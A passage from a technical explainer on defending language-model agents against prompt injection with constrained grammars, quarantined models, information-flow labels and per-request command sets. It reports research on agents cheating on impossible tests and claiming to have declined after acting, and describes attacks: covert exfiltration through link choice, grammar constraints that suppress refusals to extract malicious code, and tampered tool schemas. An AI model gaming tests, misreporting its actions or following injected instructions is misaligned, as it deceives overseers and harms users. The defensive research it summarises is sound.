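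Agents can use such channels fairly accurately. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested six ways of encoding private information in an agent's web requests, including by varying their number, order, timing and size. Choosing among addresses worked best, with the receiver recovering the information correctly from a single request in 93.8 percent of cases.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a similar flaw. According to Willison, its tool for loading web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already loaded. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site of nested links and learned a user's name, home city and employer from the path Claude took through them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on loaded pages. This prevents the attack but also stops Claude from clicking through a website as a person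 would.

### Ways to close an open argument

The most direct method is an enumeration, a list of permitted values. If the mail assistant may reply only with one of eight prepared sentences, the text adds 3 bits instead of 657, and the attacker can't write any of it. But the assistant can no longer answer a question that nobody foresaw. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) notes that writing such lists by hand for each domain is tedious and may leave out legitimate messages. In its system, a language model derives the fields and permitted values from past harmless conversations, and an ordinary program enforces them. This saves work, but the list may still omit legitimate values that didn't appear in those conversations.

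A developer can set a maximum for amounts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who will sometimes believe a lie, so software limits the refunds the employee can grant. A limit of $1,000 would have stopped the inflated refund of $1,074.99 in the marketplace dispute described earlier, but it would also have blocked any larger legitimate refund and allowed an unjustified one of $999.

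Limiting a field's length reduces its capacity in proportion. Cutting the reply from 100 characters to 20 reduces its capacity from 657 bits to 131, which is still enough to encode two card numbers. Most useful replies need more than 20 characters. A length limit does little to protect a field that a shell reads, since a dangerous option may be only a few characters long.

Instead of writing a value, the model can output an identifier that trusted code looks up in a table. The mail assistant already does this with its contacts: it writes "Ben" and the mail program supplies Ben's address, so the model cannot invent an address or add an option to it. The agent can refer only to things already in the table, and the method is safe only if an attacker can't add entries. A numbered list of links from the inbox would be unsafe because an attacker could add links by sending an email. ChatGPT had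 the same weakness with Radware's links.

Lists of permitted websites cause more trouble than they seem to, because a site can do more than show pages. In cases that Willison collected, attackers could get data out through sites that developers had allowed:

- Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, could connect to Anthropic's own programming interface, where an attacker with an account could receive uploaded files.
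- The email program Superhuman could load images from a Google address that also hosts online forms, and a form stores whatever the program sends it.
- Salesforce's agent trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it.

Developers had approved a site by name without checking everything it could do, much as they had with shell commands. OpenAI adds that many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that strict lists cause frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through without reading them. Some site owners ask OpenAI to leave their sites out of its index of known addresses, and OpenAI then asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

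A developer can also restrict some arguments of a command and leave others open. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) points out that arguments have different roles. An agent that summarises a web page for a colleague has to use text from the page in the message, but the page should not determine the recipient. Blocking any call that contains outside text would make the task impossible, while allowing outside text in every argument would let an attacker choose the recipient.

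For the mail assistant, this could mean letting it write free text in replies but send them only to the five contacts. A stranger could no longer receive the salary letter directly, but he could still try to get a false statement or a harmful link into a message to Carla. The assistant also could not answer a new customer until the user added that person to the address book.

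## When the grammar leaves no way to refuse, or comes from an untrusted party

The restrictions described so far take options away from an attacker. A grammar can also take away the model's ability to decline, which it needs to behave safely.

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests with ordinary sentences such as "I can't help with that". A grammar for commands or program code usually excludes such sentences. If L(G) contains no refusal, the mask redistributes the probability of refusing among the permitted outputs. This is how the reluctant mail assistant went from forwarding mail in 6 percent of runs to forwarding it in 60 percent.

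Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, measured this effect on requests for malicious programs. Constraining output to a benign, ordinary programming-language grammar raised the share of harmful responses by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models, including GPT-5. A stricter measure, which counted only code that worked as requested, rose by about 22 points. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 85 to 87 percent of a sample of 100.

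The attacker in this experiment is the user, who also chooses the grammar. A stranger who emails the mail assistant can't choose its grammar. But a grammar has the same effect on refusals no matter who chose it, so a developer who adds one for reliability may disable part of the model's safety training without noticing.

Some commercial services let a model refuse without following the schema. OpenAI returns a refusal in a separate field. In Anthropic's version, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. That version has been generally available since February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). According to Anthropic's documentation for the earlier test version, a refusal comes with the usual success code, so the host program has to check the stated reason for stopping.

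These exits are for safety refusals. When the input is merely unsuitable, the model still tries to fill in the schema, and OpenAI warns that it may invent values if the input is unrelated to the fields. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

### CodeShield

Zhang and colleagues also developed a defence, CodeShield, which trains a model to write harmless code when it cannot refuse in words. They want the model to rank its possible responses to a malicious request like this, where ≻ means "preferred to":

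```
refusal in words  ≻  harmless code  ≻  harmful code
```

If the grammar permits ordinary language, the model should refuse a harmful request. If it permits only code, the model can't refuse in words and should write harmless code instead. Ordinary safety training covers only refusals and harmful responses, so it doesn't teach the model a harmless alternative for when it can't refuse.

To build the training data, they filtered 744 requests for malicious code from an existing safety dataset and had a language model expand them to 2,000. For each request they collected three kinds of response:

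- a refusal in words, written by another model
- harmful code that the model under training had produced under a code grammar
- five pieces of harmless code, drawn at random from a public collection and unrelated to the request

Each harmless piece goes into two pairs. One pair ranks the refusal above it, and the other ranks it above the harmful code. That makes ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all. The training method is direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to favor the better response in each pair. If p is the request, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other one, it minimises the average of this loss:

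```
s(p, y) = β × log( P_new(y | p) / P_old(y | p) )
loss    = −log σ( s(p, y⁺) − s(p, y⁻) )
```

Here P_old is the model before training, P_new is the model during training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, relative to the other, than it was under the old model. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to keep it useful.

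A single fixed reply, such as a program that does nothing, would be simpler to teach, but whoever supplies the grammar can exclude it. GPT-5 often responded with one particular do-nothing statement, and when the grammar no longer allowed it, the share of harmful responses on one benchmark rose from 55 to 70 percent. Random pieces of real code vary in structure, so a grammar that excluded them all would also exclude much of what a malicious program needs.

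Zhang and colleagues tested CodeShield on three small models and compared it with training on refusals alone. These are the average shares of malicious requests that led to harmful responses on two benchmarks:

| Model | Code grammar | Original | Refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | No | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Yes | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
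| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | No | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Yes | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Refusal training worked well for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B when the grammar allowed refusals, but barely helped when it didn't. CodeShield worked in both conditions. Even when an attacker could revise the grammar up to ten times for each request, at most 12.6 percent of requests succeeded against CodeShield on either benchmark.

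The effect on usefulness varied by model. The share of ordinary programming tasks solved at the first attempt, averaged over two benchmarks, fell from 68.6 to 66.9 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and rose from 49.3 to 51.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. For LLaMA3-8B it fell from 53.7 to 46.9 percent, a large drop, although refusal training alone lowered that model's score slightly more. All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may differ for larger ones.

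CodeShield does not transfer easily to agents. There are endless harmless programs, but the mail assistant has only two commands that don't affect anyone's mail, "read" and "stop". Archiving a random message to avoid forwarding the salary letter would create a new problem for the user.

### Commands for stopping, asking and reporting

A simpler remedy is for the agent's developer to include a refusal in the grammar. The mail assistant's "stop" already partly serves this purpose. Without it, the reluctant assistant would forward mail in 75 percent of runs instead of 60 and could never end a run by itself.

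But "stop" is ambiguous. The assistant uses it when the work is finished, when it can't continue and when an email looks suspicious, and the user can't tell which of these happened. A more informative grammar adds two commands:

```
COMMAND  →  ...  |  "ask about " N  |  "report " N " as " REASON
REASON   →  "suspicious"  |  "contradictory"  |  "not permitted"
```

The language grows from 141 commands to 221, but none of the 80 new ones moves any mail. They are useful only if the host program responds to each in a suitable way:

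| Command | When the agent should use it | What the host program should do |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | The work is finished | End the run and list everything the agent did |
| "ask about 5" | The request has two readings, or a detail is missing | Pause, show the user message 5 and the original request, and run nothing until the user answers |
| "report 9 as suspicious" | Message 9 seems to be giving the agent orders | Set message 9 aside, block forwarding for the rest of the run and alert the user |

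The host program should compose the question to the user from a template. If the model wrote it freely, an attacker's wording could end up in the question and influence the user's answer.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instructions, evidence or authority for it are incomplete. The system then asks for clarification, makes a limited check or hands the matter over. In a multi-agent system, a report can also go to the other agents. In *EARS* (2026), a specialised agent's explanation for not acting helps to coordinate the rest.

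### How often models use an exit

Some models readily use an exit when they have one. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When agents could instead end the task by submitting a fixed string that asked for human intervention, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for its o3, but fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

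*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises Gomez's study of eight models, which found a smaller effect. A channel for reporting problems cut cheating from 23.6 to 15.0 percent. A written policy against cheating cut it to 9.7 percent, and the two together cut it to 5.3 percent, with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

The policy may matter because models tend to carry on unless someone tells them when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, ran 12 models through 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and potentially serious consequences. One prompt merely mentioned that the agent could quit. Another listed situations in which it had to, such as when it could not rule out harm. These are the shares of tasks that five of the models quit:

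| Model | Told that it could quit | Told when it must quit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Across all 12 models, the average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.17 with the first prompt and by 0.40 with the second. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the second prompt. A language model gave both scores. The agents could already end a task with a written answer without either prompt, so the experiment measured the effect of instructions, not of adding an exit to a grammar.

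Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, most of them newer, on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but decline or ask for clarification on the other. The models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1 percent of those they should decline or ask about. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the second kind than on the first.

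In 17.8 percent of the runs where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. A "stop" command alone would also leave the user uninformed, which is a reason to have a separate command for reporting problems. In another 2.6 percent, the agents acted first and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Reporting the contradiction after the cancellation is honest but too late, so an agent should check the whole request before it issues an irreversible command.

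Some evidence also comes from everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an Anthropic usage study, reports that on complex tasks the company's coding agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

An attacker may also want an agent to stop. An email that only looks dangerous could keep the mail assistant from sorting the inbox, and an agent told to quit whenever it can't rule out harm is probably easy to stop this way. Repeated false alarms could also teach the user to dismiss real ones. Neither Bonagiri and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested stops provoked by an attacker, so how often this would work is unknown. The attack does less damage if the assistant sets aside only the message it reports and continues with the other 19. The program could also combine repeated reports about one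 sender into a single alert.

### Grammars written by strangers

The mail assistant's developer wrote its whole grammar, but many agents get part of theirs from outside. A server that uses MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, sends the agent's software a list with each tool's name, description and a JSON Schema for its arguments (*Attested Tool-Server Admission*, 2026). If the software compiles those schemas into its grammar, whoever runs the server decides part of what the agent can express. Standard MCP tool definitions contain nothing that lets the software verify who wrote them or whether anyone has altered them (*ETDI*, 2025).

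Schemas can also come from a model provider's customers. Several providers let callers submit a schema or grammar with each request, and a caller may be someone the model should refuse.

An exact mask enforces whatever grammar it receives, so it enforces an untrusted party's grammar as strictly as the developer's. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that a deliberately hostile grammar can steer a model into producing unsafe content despite its safety training.

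The most reliable remedy is for the operator, the person or company running the agent, to choose which tools the agent may use and write a fixed schema for each, with narrow arguments and a way to decline. If a server later offers a new tool or a wider schema, the agent's grammar stays the same. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes a system already in use that keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and a tamper-evident log. A model provider can't write every customer's schema, but it can keep refusals outside the schema.

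Operators who accept outside schemas should review them first. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCP-Scan, a program that looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions before an agent is deployed. A person can check whether each field is necessary and whether a list of permitted values could replace any free text. But a tool's code may do something its description omits. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends comparing the two and disabling tools whose code doesn't match their description.

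A review covers only the version that the reviewer saw. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a scenario in which a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker breaks into it and changes a tool's description. MCP has no built-in way to detect this change. The remedy is pinning. The operator stores a hash of the approved definition, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, and the software rejects any definition whose hash doesn't match.

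A hash of the definition doesn't cover the program behind it. For servers that run on the operator's own machine, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes signed releases in which one hash covers the definition, the code and its dependencies. The agent's software checks the publisher's signature on every later release. The signature proves who published a release, not that it is safe, and a server that downloads part of its code while running can still change without a new release. Pinning also preserves any flaw in the approved version, so the operator has to repeat the review whenever the publisher fixes one.

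## Restricting what a model that reads untrusted text can pass on

In the designs described so far, the model that issues commands also reads strangers' email. A developer can instead divide the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the email but can't act, and the grammar restricts its answers to a fixed format. A privileged model issues the commands and learns about the email only through those answers.

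For the mail assistant, software could show the quarantined model one message at a time and limit its answer with this grammar:

```
ANSWER  →  "newsletter" | "bill" | "meeting request" | "personal" | "other"
```

The mail program adds the message number, so the privileged model receives lines such as "4: newsletter". If the user has asked it to archive the newsletters, it issues "archive 4". A hostile email may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can still output only one of these five answers, so the attacker's instructions never reach the privileged model.

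### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed this division of work in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His design has a third part, the controller, which is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores the data. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only this name.
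2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary when it shows the reply to the user.

The privileged model can therefore move text around without reading it, much as the mail assistant writes "Ben" and leaves Ben's address to the mail program, but it can't base a decision on that text. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains, and data dependent if the right calls vary with the data. Summarising an email is data independent, while archiving the newsletters is data dependent. By their classification, about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent. The share ranges from 5 percent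 of the office tasks to 44 percent of the banking tasks.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller may check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. The mail assistant's five-answer grammar fits this exception. Any other output stays hidden in a variable, because it could contain another injection.

He nevertheless called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also get the quarantined model to write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data to a website.

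### Numbers and fixed choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let more information through. Their quarantined model may pass on four types of value:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, which have decimals
- Booleans, which are either true or false
- choices from a list of texts that the developer has checked in advance

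They argue that none of these can contain an attacker's instruction. The quarantined model may return free text only in hidden variables, as in Willison's design. But the privileged model may send the quarantined model anything, because the quarantined model can't act on it.

They call a group of values a handoff. A handoff can include lists, but they limit the length of these because a long enough list of harmless values could spell out a message. The structured-output features of commercial models make the quarantined model follow the handoff's schema. The developer has to design a suitable handoff for each application. An empty handoff gives the stricter design, in which the quarantined model passes nothing on.

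The general definition sets no limit on the size of an integer. A 100-digit number can hold about as much information as 50 characters of text, so an attacker could in principle encode a short instruction in it. The privileged model would have to decode the number and then obey the instruction, which seems unlikely, but a developer can rule this out by limiting the integer's range.

### Agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

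Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary version and a defended one. All three have to make decisions based on text from strangers:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

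The shopping agent used GPT-4o and had to buy products that matched 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Its completion rate was low because the benchmark is hard. An earlier agent with specially trained models reached only 28.7 percent. WebShop has no customer reviews, so GPT-4o wrote some. In the defended version, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

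The attacker added text to one review of the right product to make the agent leave the page and buy something else. Jacob and colleagues counted only products that the agent usually chose without an attack. An attack succeeded if, in at least three of five runs, the agent visited the product's page but bought another item.

The calendar agent, also based on GPT-4o, arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. In each pair, one person was the agent's user and the other was the attacker, who asked for the user's calendar. Every event in the calendar contained a marker phrase, and the attack succeeded if the phrase appeared in any of the agent's emails. In the defended version, the quarantined model reduced the attacker's emails to a list of one-hour slots. The privileged model compared these with the calendar and decided whether to reply or finish, and a separate model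 wrote any reply.

The ordinary versions of both agents could already do very little. The shopping agent could only search and click buttons, and the calendar agent could only reply or finish. The attacks still worked because clicks were enough to buy the wrong product, and replies contained free text that could include the calendar's contents. The defence worked mainly by restricting what the acting model read.

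The bug-fixing agent had far more freedom, since it could run any shell command. It used Claude Sonnet 4 on 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of problems in public software projects. The attacker added a request to create an unrelated file to each report. The defended version works in four steps:

1. The quarantined model reads the report and explores the code. Its handoff gives the kind of bug, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as the suspected source of the bug.
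2. A planning model that has not seen the report uses the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans.
3. Another quarantined model compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan and repairs the code.

With this design, the agent fixed fewer than a third as many bugs as the ordinary version did. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the report's text, which often explains what the program should have done. The handoff gives only the location and general kind of a fault, such as "wrong result in lines 40 to 52", which is much less informative than a user's description of the result they expected. By contrast, the slots and review scores happened to contain nearly everything the other two agents needed.

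Each experiment used a single fixed attack text, and Jacob and colleagues report no attacks adapted to the defence. A request for a new file cannot be passed on as line numbers, so the zero attack success rates mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. An attacker who knew the design would try to falsify the line numbers instead.

### Short hints instead of types

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that overlaps with the earlier one, describes a design that allows only short free-text hints. An exploring model reads everything, including the untrusted text, and follows the acting model's progress. At each step it may send the acting model a hint of at most 100 characters about what to do next. A short hint may be enough because the acting model already has the rest of the context. Another language model acts as a detector and blocks hints that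 look like injections.

They tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, to which they had added injected instructions:

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| No communication between the two models | 0% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

The hints restored all the usefulness that complete separation had removed. The 62.5 percent is not directly comparable with the 14.6 percent for typed handoffs, because the experiments used different models and selections of bugs. Hu and colleagues did not test the typed design.

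They did test an attack adapted to their own design. They used PAIR, the automated method that Robey and colleagues had tried on robots, to write short hints that might persuade the acting model to do harm. They then added text to the bug report telling the exploring model to copy such a hint word for word. The copying step, tested separately, worked every time. This supports the pessimistic assumption behind all these designs, that an attacker can fully control the model that reads his text.

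The acting model did not follow the hints in any of the single-step tests, but over complete tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 cases five times each without another success, so chance seems to have played a large part. Still, an attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying.

They state that the design offers no formal guarantee. It relies on the difficulty of writing an injection that is short, gets past the detector and still misleads a strong model. A handoff of bounded numbers and fixed choices doesn't rely on that difficulty, but it left the agent with too little information when the task involved bug reports. Hints of this length also made the agent about twice as expensive to run as the ordinary one.

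### Labels and types in FIDES

Text kept in a hidden variable can still reach the privileged model later. The defended calendar agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it, but its privileged model also reads the calendar. The next time the user arranges a meeting, that model could treat a hostile description as if it came from the user, unless the software tracks where the text came from. The calendar experiment did not test for this.

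FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Anna and Ben may read message 6, and Ben and Carla may read message 11, only Ben may receive a summary of both.

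Before a tool runs, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second requires every recipient of the data to have permission to read it.

In a simple agent, one stranger's email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the first policy then blocks every consequential call. To avoid this, FIDES uses variables to hide any tool results that would worsen the conversation's label, and shows the privileged model the rest. The privileged model can query a quarantined model for information about a hidden value.

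One of their examples is a request to check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event:

1. The privileged model calls the tool that reads email, and FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model whether the text contains a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be true or false.
3. It asks to see this answer, and FIDES reveals it.
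4. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the meeting, which go into another variable.
5. It creates the event with these details, without having read them.

Step 3 reveals untrusted data to the privileged model, so the first policy would block step 5. To permit such tasks, FIDES can add a third label for the data's type, and it orders the types by how much information they can carry:

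```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

Here ⊑ means "can carry no more than". A developer can then write a policy that accepts untrusted data in a consequential call if the data has type bool. Costa and colleagues justify this by noting that the untrusted text can exert only one bit of influence through a boolean answer.

The labels do not record how many answers the privileged model has seen, because in this kind of ordering, combining two values of type bool gives bool again. After 20 untrusted true-or-false answers, outsiders may have had 20 bits of influence, but the label is still bool. A developer who wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately.

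The FIDES labels also cover only direct flows of data, such as a secret copied into an email. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer, for example, that a confidential message contained a meeting request.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared three designs with and without policy checks. The basic planner reads all tool results directly. The variable-passing planner never sees untrusted results and can't ask about them. FIDES hides them but can query and reveal them. The attacks used GPT-4o, and the completion rates, which are averages over the benchmark's four environments, come from runs without attacks:

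| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Variable passing | No | 0 | 47% | 18% |
| Variable passing | Yes | 0 | 46% | 20% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Without policy checks, FIDES allowed about as many injections as AgentDojo's tool filter, which allowed 20. Its privileged model could then read an untrusted text in full and act on it. Keeping text in variables therefore protects an agent only if the software restricts when the model can open them.

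Costa and colleagues found no successful injections against the variable-passing planner, even without policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 12, but they rejected all of them after checking the cases by hand. This result contradicts their statement that every planner allowed practical injections without policy checks.

The zeros in the table also depend on this manual review. With policy checks, the automatic scoring still recorded 20 successful attacks against the basic planner, 14 against variable passing and 3 against FIDES. AgentDojo counted some calls that a policy had blocked. In other cases the policy permitted the action, such as adding a calendar event without any participants. A third group of attacks only changed the agent's answer, for example by making it praise a particular place. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent this third kind, although a user who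 follows the advice may spend money as a result.

The security measures considerably reduced the number of completed tasks. With policy checks, FIDES completed 50 percent with GPT-4o and 61 percent with the reasoning model o1, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. FIDES still did better on average than a basic planner under the same checks. GPT-4o often failed to use the variables properly, and o1 was better at this, so the loss would probably be smaller with current models. Variable passing did worse with o1 than with GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o had completed some tasks by guessing. In one task, GPT-4o recommended a highly rated hotel without having seen the ratings.

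The experiments did not test the rule about types. Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) calls the exception for small types an escape hatch and says that FIDES's evaluation does not use it. The results support the use of labels and policies, but they don't show how safe it is to let untrusted Booleans influence consequential calls.

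### False values within permitted types

Let u be the user's request, h the handoff and H the set of all handoffs that the schema allows. If the privileged model is deterministic and has no other untrusted input, its action depends only on these two:

```
action = f(u, h)    with h in H
```

For a given request, an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can choose among at most |H| actions. If the model can return only a single Boolean, there are at most two. This guarantee is strong because a developer can try both values and see what the agent does, but the attacker can still choose the worse one.

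In an AgentDojo task that Costa and colleagues trace, a user asks an agent to look up a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers true or false, and "true" leads to a four-night booking. A review that manipulates this answer can cause the booking even if the hotel is bad. Similarly, if a user says "pay the supplier once the goods have arrived" and the agent checks this by email, a wrong answer of "true" releases the money. Limiting the answer to one bit does not limit the size of the payment.

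An attacker can do more with a hidden variable than with a Boolean, because the variable can hold any text. The policies in the AgentDojo tests checked whether untrusted data had influenced the decision to send money, but they didn't check the labels on the arguments. Under these policies, an agent could use the quarantined model to extract the account number from a bill, then pay that account without reading the number. If text in the bill caused the quarantined model to return the wrong number, the money could go to the attacker. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can be wrong and suggest a stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments. Under that policy, the agent can't pay a bill if the account number appears only in an email.

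*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In "branch steering", the attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a harmful but valid branch of a plan that a privileged model wrote in advance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar result formally: when the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call but can affect the run through the values the plan uses.

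How much a false value matters depends partly on how the software combines it with others. Suppose five honest reviews of a product yield scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and a hostile sixth review gets the quarantined model to output 0. The average falls from 8.2 to 6.8, but the median stays at 8. To push the median down to 0, the attacker needs six such reviews. He can write them so that human readers see only praise, since only the quarantined model has to follow the hidden text. In the shopping experiment, the attacker controlled only one review per product, so any false score probably had little effect on the median.

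Jacob and colleagues treated only the reviews as untrusted, and the shopping agent's privileged model still read the rest of the product page, including the description. In a real online marketplace, the seller usually writes that description. A dishonest seller could put instructions in it, and they would reach the model that clicks "buy" without a schema to restrict them.

A false handoff could also mislead the bug-fixing agent. If the quarantined model reports working login code as the source of a bug, the planning model will try to repair that code. It might introduce a weakness by mistake, even without an instruction to add one, and it would leave the real bug in place.

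Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their definition of prompt injection and list it as a limitation. In their example, an agent trades stocks according to the mood on social media, and an attacker floods the site with negative posts about one company. Reducing each post to a number doesn't help, because the attacker wants to change that number. They also note that it can be difficult to find a handoff that keeps an agent useful.

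Having the quarantined model read each message separately limits the damage a hostile email can do to the mail assistant. The sender of message 9 can falsify that message's category, but not the category of the bank's fraud warning in message 12. If the model read all 20 messages at once, one hostile email could change all 20 answers.

A single false answer can be enough for an attack to succeed, depending on the request. Suppose the user says "forward the bills to Anna", and message 9 contains a malicious link along with text that makes the quarantined model answer "bill". The privileged model then issues "forward 9 to Anna". Anna receives the link even though the privileged model followed the user's request correctly and the attacker's text never reached it.

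## Fixing or checking commands against the user's request

The mail assistant's grammar permits "forward 4 to Ben" whether or not the user has mentioned Ben. A fixed grammar can't express a rule such as "send mail only to the person the user named", because the right set of commands changes from one request to the next. The right set can also change during a task, since "forward 6 to Ben" may be harmless unless the assistant has already sent him message 11. It also depends on whether a value such as "Anna" came from the user or from a stranger's email, which a grammar engine doesn't track.

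A developer can build a new grammar for each request, or have ordinary software check each command against the request before running it. Both methods exclude the same commands if they apply the same rule, as is true of masks and validators in general.

### A grammar for each request

Suppose the user writes "forward the invoice to Anna". Before the assistant sees any email, a program replaces its grammar with this one:

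```
COMMAND  →  "forward " N " to Anna"  |  "stop"
N        →  "1" | "2" | ... | "20"
```

The new grammar has 21 commands instead of 141. The mail program then shows the assistant all 20 messages, so the assistant needs no "read" command. The program also ends the run after one command. Without that limit, the assistant could forward Anna the whole inbox, one message at a time.

An injected text can now change only which message Anna gets, or stop the task. Sending her the salary letter would still be a serious mistake, but no email can get it sent to Ben. How much an attacker can influence depends on how much the user has specified:

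| Request | Commands in the new grammar | What an injection can change |
|---|---|---|
| "Forward message 4 to Anna" | 2 | Whether Anna gets the message |
| "Forward the invoice to Anna" | 21 | Also which message she gets |
| "Archive the newsletters" | 21, with several allowed per run | Which messages leave the inbox |
| "Do what Carla's email asks" | 141 | Any command the assistant has |

The restriction works only if the program derives the grammar before anything untrusted can affect it. Suppose a model builds the grammar after reading the inbox, and one email falsely claims that Ben now handles Anna's invoices. The model might put Ben in the grammar, and the mask would enforce the attacker's choice. Text from an earlier task in the same conversation could have the same effect, so the model that writes the grammar should start with only the request and the user's address book.

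That model can still misread an honest request. Because the commands are close to English, the mail program could show the user a line such as "may send one message to Anna" before the run starts.

### Plans made before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that commit an agent to its actions early. In the action-selector pattern, the developer fixes a list of actions, and a model picks from it based on the request. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. The model never sees the actions' results, so text in them can't influence it, but a malicious customer can still influence the choice through the request. The pattern suits "forward message 4 to Anna" but not "forward the invoice to Anna", because the model would have to look for the invoice.

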